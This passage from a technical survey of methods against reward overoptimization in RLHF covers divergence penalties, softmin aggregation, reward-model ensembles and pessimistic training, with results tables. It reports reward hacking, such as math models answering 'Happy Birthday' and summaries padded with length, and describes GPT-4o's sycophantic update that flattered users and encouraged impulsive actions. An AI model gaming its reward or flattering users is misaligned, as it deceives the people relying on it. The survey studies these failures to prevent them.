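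Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to the Rényi divergences, a family whose order sets how heavily large probability ratios count. Order 1 is KL divergence, and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. They prove that for any order above 1 and a wide class of heavy tails, limiting the divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain. In their experiments with artificially heavy tails, the gold reward rose and leveled off with orders 2 to 10, whereas it had collapsed with KL divergence. Orders 2 and 4 gave the same pattern under the token attack. They kept β at 1 throughout, but a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

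### Changing the reward or the training instead

Other recent work keeps the same penalty and changes the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward can't produce catastrophic Goodhart, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes one. Its method replaces the raw score with the probability, under the Bradley–Terry rule, that the response beats a reference response. This probability lies between 0 and 1, and the paper attributes the method's stability to those limits. β still matters when the reward is bounded, because with rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, the optimal policy can make a response up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference policy does.

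Bounding the reward can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would remove the incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) moves the pessimism into the reward model by further training it not to overrate unfamiliar responses. A KL penalty greatly improved the policy trained with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with the pessimistic one. A β of zero therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer trusts the scores, since the reward model may already be pessimistic.

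Pessimism can also be built into the training procedure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards regions where small changes to its parameters have little effect on the reward. The gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty, especially when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, it did slightly worse than a KL penalty whose reference the researchers periodically reset to a newer version of the policy.

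## Softmin aggregation of several reward signals

A KL penalty needs only one score per response. When developers have several, such as one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, they usually take a weighted average, which lets a high score on one property make up for failure on another.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example. They call a response good on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. One response has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of two properties. Another has a 99 per cent chance on one property but only 45 per cent on the other. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a response's reward relative to the reference is the logarithm of its odds of being good, so the balanced response scores 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 and the lopsided one 4.6 − 0.2 = 4.4. The totals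 are equal because raising a chance from 90 to 99 per cent adds as much reward as raising one from 45 to 90, even though the lopsided response is more likely than not to fail on one property.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened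 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This is consistent with one signal outweighing another but doesn't show that averaging was the cause. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, lists changes to memory and training data as possible contributors, and doesn't give the formula for combining the signals.

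A softmin might not have helped either. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 on user feedback and −1 on the primary signal, while a frank answer scores the reverse. The two answers tie under an average and under a softmin at every temperature. The softmin gives extra weight to the lowest signal, which for the frank answer is user feedback. The softmin would have made a difference only if some third answer scored tolerably well on both signals.

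The launch decision had a similar structure. Offline tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI let the good results outweigh the testers' concerns, and later called that a mistake.

### Softmin over standardised scores

Montero and colleagues, at Apple, apply the softmin to lists of criteria. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, 16 in the main experiments, and a judge scores each response on each criterion. Their method, RVPO, first standardises each score by subtracting the group's mean for that criterion and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives Z. An earlier method, GDPO, averages each response's Z values, whereas RVPO takes their softmin, with the risk coefficient k as the inverse temperature. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly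 training makes the response more or less likely.

Standardising stops a criterion with a wide range of scores from dominating the rest. It also makes k independent of the reward's units, because every score is now in standard deviations.

If one criterion's Z rises slightly, the advantage rises by that amount times a weight,

weight on criterion j = exp(−kZⱼ) / sum of exp(−kZ) over all criteria.

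The softmin's imagined opponent would choose these weights, so a positive k focuses training on the criteria where the response did worst.

"Worst" here means worst relative to the other responses in the group, which has an odd consequence when the judge only marks pass or fail. Suppose that 2 of 16 responses meet a hard criterion and 14 meet an easy one. After standardising, a response scores 2.65 for meeting the hard criterion and −0.38 for missing it, and 0.38 for meeting the easy criterion and −2.65 for missing it. A response that meets only the hard criterion therefore has a worst score of −2.65, while one that meets only the easy criterion has a worst score of −0.38.

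| k | Weight on the missed criterion, hard one met | Advantage, hard one met | Weight on the missed criterion, easy one met | Advantage, easy one met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | −1.40 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −2.30 | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| ∞ (minimum) | 1.00 | −2.65 | 1.00 | −0.38 |

Averaging gives the two responses equal scores, but at k = 2 training strongly discourages the one that met the criterion most of the group missed. This is appropriate if the easy criterion it missed was to avoid recommending a dangerous dose, but not if it was to use a heading. If every response misses a criterion, they all get a standardised score of zero on it, so no value of k can direct training towards meeting it.

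### Results on medical questions

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 20,000 clinical prompts for 300 steps. Each prompt came with 5 to 17 criteria, which GPT-4o-mini marked as met or not. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with a scoring scheme that its makers checked against doctors' preferences. They ran each method with five random seeds and scored the models every 50 steps. The table gives the average score of the runs' best checkpoints and of their last checkpoints.

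| Method | 7B, best | 7B, final | 14B, best | 14B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Softmin, k rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Minimum | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

At 14B, softmin's best score is well above averaging's (0.254 against 0.207, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.017 and 0.032). Softmin also scores higher than taking the minimum or asking the judge for one overall score, but five runs are too few to be sure of these smaller leads. At 3B, the best scores for softmin and averaging are nearly the same (0.180 and 0.178).

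The final scores mostly reflect how often training collapsed. At 14B, averaging ended with a mean score of 0.042 and a standard deviation of 0.084, which is what four runs at zero and one at 0.21 would give. Softmin's standard deviation was 0.044, too small for any of its runs to have ended at zero. Avoiding collapse is softmin's clearest benefit in the results, though at 7B two other methods kept slightly more of their performance.

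In single runs at 7B, softmin improved accuracy, completeness and awareness of context but somewhat reduced communication quality and instruction following. Single runs showed no clear difference on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In a task with only two rewards, for calling software tools correctly and in the right format, the model learned the format faster with softmin than with averaging but ended with about the same accuracy.

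### How k was chosen

Before these comparisons, Montero and colleagues tried values of k on the 7B model, with one training run per value. They scored the runs on HealthBench itself and had no separate development set.

| k | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
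| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| ∞ (minimum) | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 rising to 2 | 0.214 | 0.132 |
| 0.25 rising to 1 | 0.209 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 rising to 5 | 0.198 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 rising to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| 1 rising to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

The scores do not vary smoothly with k. A constant k of 5 had the highest peak score, but the researchers prioritized the final score and chose the schedule from 0.5 to 2. The schedule from 1 to 2, which differed only in its starting value, had the lowest peak score and a final score of zero. In a separate selection, the researchers chose this schedule for science questions.

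Much of this variation is probably chance. When the researchers repeated the chosen schedule with five seeds, its average final score was 0.152 instead of 0.204, with a standard deviation of 0.040. Such a drop is normal after picking the best of a dozen noisy results. The mean score for plain averaging barely changed, from 0.026 to 0.022, so softmin still outperformed it. The evidence for this particular k is much weaker. The researchers used it unchanged at 3B and 14B, which makes the 14B result a fairer test, although the same benchmark had guided the choice.

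They also offer a rule of thumb. Setting the softmin's approximate variance penalty, k/2 times the variance across criteria, equal to the typical size of the worst standardised score gives

k = 2 × average size of the worst score / average variance.

In their runs, the value of k given by the rule settled near 4.4 within a few steps, more than twice the highest value in the schedule they chose. The closest constant value they tried, 5, had the best peak score but a poor final score. The approximation also requires k times the typical deviation to be small. With averaging, a response's standardised scores typically deviated from their mean by about 0.6, so the product at k = 4.4 is about 2.6. Montero and colleagues present the rule as a guide to the scale of k and say it needs further validation.

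The right k also depends on the size of the group. If only one response misses a criterion, it scores −3.9 on that criterion in a group of 16 but only −1.7 in a group of 4, so the same k penalizes the miss far more heavily in the larger group.

A simpler change may work as well as softmin with any value of k. The criteria came with labels such as "essential" and "optional", but multiplying a pass-or-fail mark by a priority has no effect if the marks are then standardised, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the priority. RVPO in its usual form therefore treats essential and optional criteria alike. When the researchers applied the priorities after standardising and then took an ordinary average, the final score was 0.213, against 0.204 for softmin. Each score comes from a single run, but averaging may have failed partly because it had lost the information about which criteria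 mattered.

### What happens when a signal is noisy

A low score can mean a bad response or a bad judge, and the softmin treats both the same way. To measure this, Montero and colleagues corrupted the scores for the criterion that was consistently weakest in their 3B runs, then recorded how much weight that criterion received relative to an equal share.

| Corruption | Softmin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
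| None | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter of marks flipped | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Half of marks flipped | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes changed to fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |

When half the marks are flipped, a pass-or-fail signal contains no information, yet the minimum gives it more than twice its share of the weight. This is probably because random marks fail about half of the responses regardless of their other scores, so the corrupted criterion is often the lowest. Softmin limits the damage by spreading weight over several low scores.

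HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01, so the extra weight did no detectable harm. The errors were independent from one response to the next, so the policy could not exploit them. The researchers did not test a judge that consistently misjudges some feature of the text. Softmin would reduce the influence of a judge that overrates such a feature, but it would increase the influence of one that underrates it.

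### Transforming each reward before adding

Wang and colleagues handle their own example by transforming each reward before summing. If r is the reward for one property and r₀ is the reference response's reward, they replace r with log(1/(1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))), the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on that property. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the total is the log-probability that the response is good on every property. The balanced response has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the lopsided one 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45. With a KL coefficient of 1, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

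Multiplying the judgements is correct only if they are independent for a given response, which Wang and colleagues assume. If two reward models check nearly the same thing, multiplying their judgements counts one risk twice.

The reference reward takes the place of the temperature. The weight on each property equals the probability that the response fails it. If the references are very high, every response probably fails every property, so all the weights are close to 1 and the total ranks responses by the plain sum of their rewards. If the references are very low, each transformed reward is close to −exp(−(r − r₀)), so the total ranks responses as a softmin of r − r₀ at T = 1 would. Lowering the references therefore makes the method more sensitive to the weakest property, up to the sensitivity of that softmin.

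The researchers set the threshold for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of 64 responses from the untrained policy, and they set the one for harmlessness using stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". The transformed sum did better than the plain sum on the two properties together at every KL strength they tried.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, adapt a curve that economists use for risk aversion. It has three settings: a threshold, a slope below it, and a rate at which gains above it lose value. They searched a small grid on separate validation data and chose a threshold of 0, a doubled slope below it and a logarithm above it, applied only to the harmlessness reward. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the resulting 2-billion-parameter model to one trained on the plain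 sum in 75 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. The researchers chose the settings that maximised the average of the two win rates, although the method is meant to remedy averaging.

### The weakest step in a chain of reasoning

One false step can ruin a mathematical solution, however good the other steps are. A process reward model scores each step, and standard reinforcement learning adds up the scores, which rewards a model for writing more of whatever kind of step scores well. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that reinforcement learning on the sum collapsed at training step 25. The model learned to write high-scoring plans without then solving the problem.

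Their alternative, PURE, multiplies each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights summing to 1, and adds up the results. This total is the softmin's reweighted average without the KL penalty, so it lies slightly below the softmin at the same temperature. They set T to 0.1, which brings the total close to the lowest score.

PURE raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.5 to 49.3 per cent. Training on whether the final answer was correct reached 48.3 per cent, and combining the two methods, with known answers for a tenth of the problems, reached 53.3 per cent. However, reward hacking eventually occurred in every experiment that used only the process reward model, starting at about training step 270 in one run. The mathematics model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward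 model reads from left to right, so it scores such a step highly before any later text shows that there is no solution. Changing the temperature cannot correct this when a response has only one step, because there is only one score to aggregate.

Cheng and colleagues compared three temperatures on a general 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was 45.6 per cent at T = 0.1 and 42.8 per cent at both 0.01 and 1. Most of the gap between the two lower temperatures comes from about four problems on two small competition sets. The T = 0.1 figures also match those of a different configuration in the main results on all five benchmarks, so they may be a copying error. The test therefore provides little evidence that 0.1 works better than the other two temperatures.

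A similar temperature can be used to train process reward models. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train one using only the correctness of final answers. Their method predicts the probability of an error up to each step and combines these predictions with weights that favour the highest. Their theory requires a low temperature, but using only the highest prediction failed in practice because the model then gave meaningful predictions only at the last step.

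They tried 20 temperatures from 0.1 to 2 on one part of a benchmark, chose 1.0, and used it for the other parts. With a different model and dataset, the best value was 0.2. Higher temperatures helped on hard problems, where errors are common, and hurt on easy ones. The best temperature therefore depended on how often solutions were wrong, which developers can measure if they have labelled examples.

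### Priority for the worst-off

The same formulas can combine the preferences of different people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fitted to a mixed population learns the average of its preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

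The method sorts users into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best explains that person's choices and then refitting the models. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model over the original when judging by each group's tastes.

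| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, A outnumbers B ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Lowest group first | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Group B gained a lot and group A lost nothing, though with 50 test prompts, differences of a few points mean little. A single answer could also satisfy both groups' tastes. Where that is impossible, raising the lowest group's reward has to lower the rewards of other groups.

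MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all responses and then takes the lowest average, whereas RVPO compares scores within each response. In MaxMin-RLHF, a group's gain on one prompt can therefore make up for its loss on another. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, adding a constant to one group's scores can also change which group counts as worst off without changing anyone's preferences. Identifying the worst-off group therefore requires first deciding how to compare the groups' scores.

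Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, handle this by assuming a baseline policy that gives every objective the same expected reward. They combine non-negative rewards with a power mean, (weighted sum of rᵖ)^(1/p), where p is at most 1. At p = 1 this is the average, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Montero and colleagues show that the softmin is the logarithm of a power mean of exponentiated rewards, with p = −k. Multiplying every reward by the same factor leaves the power mean's rankings unchanged, while the softmin's rankings stay the same when the same amount is added to every reward.

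Xiong and Singh call p the degree of fairness and suggest learning it from data on people's preferences. That would be a poor way to set a parameter that represents doubt about a reward model, since people's preferences do not show how accurate the model is. A parameter that represents fairness still has to be chosen even when the scores are perfectly accurate. Better reward models would therefore be a reason to raise the temperature if it represents doubt, but not if it represents fairness.

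A softmin over groups also requires choosing a temperature. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) report in *APPA* that Park and colleagues, who applied this formula to people in 2024, chose its parameter by hand from five values ranging from the minimum to the maximum. APPA instead gives each group a weight that rises when its past rewards have been low. It improved the worst group's result by up to 28 per cent over averaging, and in most configurations it scored higher overall than taking the minimum. But the automatic weights also have settings: a temperature of 0.1, a memory factor of 0.8 and a fairness threshold of 0.99, above which the method returns to plain averaging.

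*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, includes both meanings. Each objective might represent a moral theory that could be correct, in which case caution means avoiding a terrible result under any of the theories. Or each might represent one person's preferences, and the same formula then implements fairness between people.

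The researchers tested several formulas in small grid worlds, where an agent earns one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects. One formula, the sum of 1 − exp(−r) over the objectives, ranks options exactly as a softmin at T = 1 does. In a task that involved carrying breakable bottles, it scored 4.6 at the original scale and −16.3 when they multiplied the task reward by 100. With the same change, a formula that used a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses fell only from 5.6 to 5.4, but it fell to −4.3 when they multiplied the side-effect reward by 100 instead.

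Smith and colleagues avoid a strict minimum because, with dozens of objectives, almost any action makes at least one of them worse. An agent that judges each action by its worst result will therefore usually do nothing. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when it rejects an action under the softmin that it would have chosen under the average, and it has no other usable plan.

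## Taking the minimum over an ensemble of reward models

The softmin methods in the last section mostly combined scores for different qualities, such as accuracy and tone, which can differ without any of them being wrong. An ensemble is a group of reward models that are all meant to measure the same thing. If their scores for a response differ, at least one must be wrong, and a developer can see this without knowing the response's true quality.

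### Why the models disagree on unfamiliar text

Many reward models fit the same set of human comparisons about equally well, and which one a developer gets depends on random choices during training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much those choices matter. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then turned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models per size.

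The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones matched the human choice 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed more when one of them was used to select the best of several responses. Models from other pretraining runs scored the selected response much lower, while models from the same pretraining run gave scores closer to the inflated one. With 16 responses to choose from, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL coefficient was low.

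The reward models are all trained on the same comparisons, so they give similar scores to text like that in the comparisons. On other text, their scores depend partly on their random initialisation. A policy trained against one reward model drifts towards text that this model happens to overrate, but a model initialised differently may not overrate it.

### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

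- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

The mean offers only partial protection, because if one model in five overrates a response by 5 points, the reward still rises by 1. With the minimum, a response gets too high a reward only if every model overrates it. The variance rule penalises disagreement in either direction, so a response can lose value when one model scores it higher. If five models all score a response 1, its value is 1. If one of them raises its score to 5, the mean rises to 1.8 but the variance rises to 2.56, so at λ = 0.5 the value falls to 0.52, which is lower than any model's score.

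Taking the minimum can fail because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so each model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by a different constant. If one model's constant is far below the others', that model gives the lowest score for every response, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

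### What Coste and colleagues found

Coste and colleagues had a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a family of open language models, write two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between the answers, and its score served as the gold reward. Because human annotators often disagree, they also made a version of the data with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then trained five much smaller Pythia reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments, using the same pretraining and data but different seeds.

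The first test of the ensemble used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500 and noisy labels, the mean of five models still led to overoptimization, while the minimum and the variance rule did not. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75 per cent higher than the average for single reward models with noisy labels, and up to about 30 per cent higher with clean ones. But the choice of rule made little difference to how often an ensemble's answer beat a single model's, so most of the gain in that test came from using five models instead of one. With noisy labels, the win rates were 57.8 per cent for the mean, 58.3 for the minimum and 58.2 for the variance rule.

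The rules differed more in reinforcement learning, where the researchers ran 3,000 steps of PPO, a standard algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with β = 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, and its performance suffered considerably. This makes sense because a high β discourages every departure from the reference policy, whereas an ensemble mainly discourages departures that its members score differently.

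Disagreement among the five models was also a warning sign during training. With noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20 per cent under the variance rule with λ = 0.1.

For their main results, the researchers used λ = 0.5 because it performed best, and for each method they chose the β with the best final performance. They measured performance by gold score, which real projects don't have. Most reasonable values of λ worked well, though, so the choice of λ may not matter much. Ordinary validation would be a poor substitute for the gold score, because in the best-of-n tests the reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did.

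### The size of the ensemble

Coste and colleagues say that a major advantage of taking the minimum is that it has no hyperparameters to tune. But later in the paper they call the ensemble's size a hyperparameter, and a short calculation shows that this size sets the degree of pessimism.

Suppose that each model's score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The lowest of several scores tends to fall below the true quality, and the expected gap grows with the number of models. For three models, it is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations of the error. The table also shows the gap when the errors are correlated, and the chance that every model in an ensemble misses a given exploit if each independently has a one-in-five chance of catching it.

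| Models | Gap, independent errors | Gap, correlation 0.5 | Gap, correlation 0.8 | Chance that none catches the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 11% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 | practically 0 |

The gap between the minimum and the mean affects training because errors are larger on unfamiliar text. If they were equally large for every response, the gap would be the same everywhere and would have no effect. Taking the minimum of five models works much like taking the mean minus 1.16 standard deviations, and going from five models to ten raises that coefficient by a third. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the mean minus one standard deviation, which is about as pessimistic as the minimum of four models (1.03).

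The same calculation lets us compare the minimum with the variance rule. With five models and λ = 0.5, the expected variance penalty is 0.4 times the square of the error's standard deviation. Taking the minimum is therefore more pessimistic than the variance rule only when that standard deviation is below about 2.9 points.

Correlation between the models' errors shrinks the gap between their average score and their lowest. Each error has a part shared by all the models and a part specific to one model. The shared part moves all the scores together, so taking the lowest doesn't correct it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the minimum over ten models is less pessimistic than the minimum over three models with independent errors.

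Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four clearly outperformed ensembles of three, while four and five usually performed about equally, so they suggest using four or five. In practice, hardware may limit the number, since every member has to score every response during training. If a team uses five models because five fit in memory, that choice also affects how pessimistic the training is.

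### Errors that every member shares

Reward models from different pretraining runs make more diverse ensembles. In best-of-n tests on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries chosen by the mean score of five such models beat the untrained policy's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single model. The minimum did worse overall in their tests than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, but the differences were generally small, and cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models.

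Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. News summaries from a model trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. In each case every model in the ensemble rewarded the change, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

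Ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but too little far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, people who compared Reddit summaries slightly preferred longer ones. Every reward model could learn that preference, but the data contained few summaries long enough for any of them to learn when to stop rewarding length.

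An example from Coste and colleagues seems to show another shared blind spot. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly said that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained on the minimum gave a more varied answer but put Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance rule put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. The researchers describe the results of both cautious rules as strong, and the answers are less repetitive. But reward models with 44 million parameters probably don't encode the airport's location, and five of them would contain no more information about it than one.

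A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit for the mean. Suppose a training process produces reward models at random, and a developer trains the best policy for the mean of n of them at a fixed β. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the developer had used the average of all the models the process could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy therefore approaches the best possible result at that β if this average is correct, but adding models does not remove any bias in the average.

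The rate is also little help in deciding how many models are enough. The bound on the gap includes a constant that can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute score. For scores between −1 and 1 and a β of 0.1, that is about 5 billion. The minimum doesn't settle on an average. With normal errors, it keeps falling as the ensemble grows, so extra models make it more pessimistic without making it more accurate.

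### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues treat the mean and the minimum as the softmin's two temperature limits, and the variance rule as an approximation of it. Using the mean therefore assumes that disagreement among the scores doesn't matter, using the minimum allows for a reward model that is arbitrarily wrong, and using the variance rule assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

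They illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspicious response highly while two flag it as bad. If the eight give it 1 and the two give it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1.

| T | Softmin | Mean − variance/(2T) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At T = 0.1 the variance rule is far too harsh, as it was in the earlier example with three scores. At T = 1 and T = 0.5 it is too lenient, because the variance doesn't show which side the minority is on. The variance would be the same if eight models gave −1 and two gave 1. At T = 1 the variance rule subtracts 0.32 from the mean in both cases, while the softmin subtracts 0.42 when the two minority scores are −1 and only 0.21 when they are 1. A developer who wants a few low scores to count for more than a few high ones should prefer the softmin,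 if the ensemble is large enough to reveal such a split.

Hahami and colleagues also propose a default for λ. They set T equal to the KL coefficient β, so the approximation's λ of 1/(2T) becomes 1/(2β), and the developer only has to choose β.

Experiments by Coste and colleagues suggest that this default can be far too strong. They used λ = 0.5 with β = 0.01, where the formula gives λ = 50. At that value, a standard deviation of 0.2 points among the models' scores would reduce a response's reward by 2 points. The default also rises without limit as β approaches zero, so a developer who weakens the KL penalty automatically strengthens the penalty on disagreement. Hahami and colleagues suggest that T could instead be a multiple of β, but someone would then have to choose the multiple.

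The default requires calibration, meaning that the variance among the models must match the real uncertainty about the reward. Errors that the models share make this variance too small. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance within the ensemble captures only a fifth of the error variance, and λ would have to be five times as large to compensate. Even then, the penalty would be zero wherever the models agreed on a wrong score. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for some of this miscalibration. To reduce it, they recommend fitting reward models to annotators' stated confidence with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a predicted probability and its target. AI judges can supply these confidence ratings cheaply.

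### Cheaper ensembles and reward distributions

Several newer methods estimate uncertainty without keeping many reward models in memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use one reward model and look at its last layer, which turns a list of numbers representing the response into a score. If e is that list and M summarises the lists for all the training examples, the uncertainty is

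b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e).

The square root is large when the response differs from the training examples in ways that the last layer represents. The coefficient b sets the size of the region of plausible last-layer weights, and it must be larger if the developer wants more confidence that the region contains the right weights. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, so choosing b for a real model is partly a matter of judgement.

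Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the worst weights in that region. It uses one set of weights for all of the policy's responses, whereas an ensemble minimum can use a different model for each response. Suppose one plausible reward function scores two responses 1 and −1, another scores them −1 and 1, and a policy produces both responses equally often. Taking the minimum for each response gives the policy an average of −1. Its average under either function is 0, so its worst case under AdvPO is 0. AdvPO is therefore less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

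Other methods predict a whole distribution of rewards. Hahami and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Dorka that learns the quantiles of the reward and trains the policy on the lower ones, so the developer has to choose which quantiles to use. They also describe a 2025 method by Sun and colleagues that extends the Bradley–Terry rule to give a reward distribution and penalises the policy for uncertainty in the reward. In a 2026 method they describe, Yang and colleagues put a normal distribution over the reward using only the model's last layer. The variance formula is exact for a normal distribution, but it still needs a λ. Another 2026 method, by Xu and colleagues, instead uses the uncertainty to decide which difficult cases to send to a stronger judge.

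*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to policies instead of reward models. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into L separate parts and trains a policy on each with a variant of DPO. It then puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A response is therefore likely only if every policy gives it a reasonably high probability.

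L sets the degree of pessimism, but raising it also leaves each policy with less data. In theory, L should be the smallest value that still makes the estimates pessimistic with high probability. A sufficient value is 3.5 × log(prompts × responses²/δ), rounded up, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. Even with one prompt, two possible responses and a δ of 5 per cent, this formula gives an L of 16. In the experiments, two policies were enough to stop overoptimization in two 7-billion-parameter models, and three were enough in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger values made the 7-billion-parameter models worse. The theoretical guarantee therefore doesn't explain why such small ensembles work.

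PEPO's answers, at its best point in training, beat those of the initial Llama model 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.7 per cent for the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues. For Mistral, one of the smaller models, the win rates were 87.2 and 82.8 per cent. The preference data came from a mixture of other models. This suits PEPO because the chi-squared method's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses.

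### Pessimism about the world

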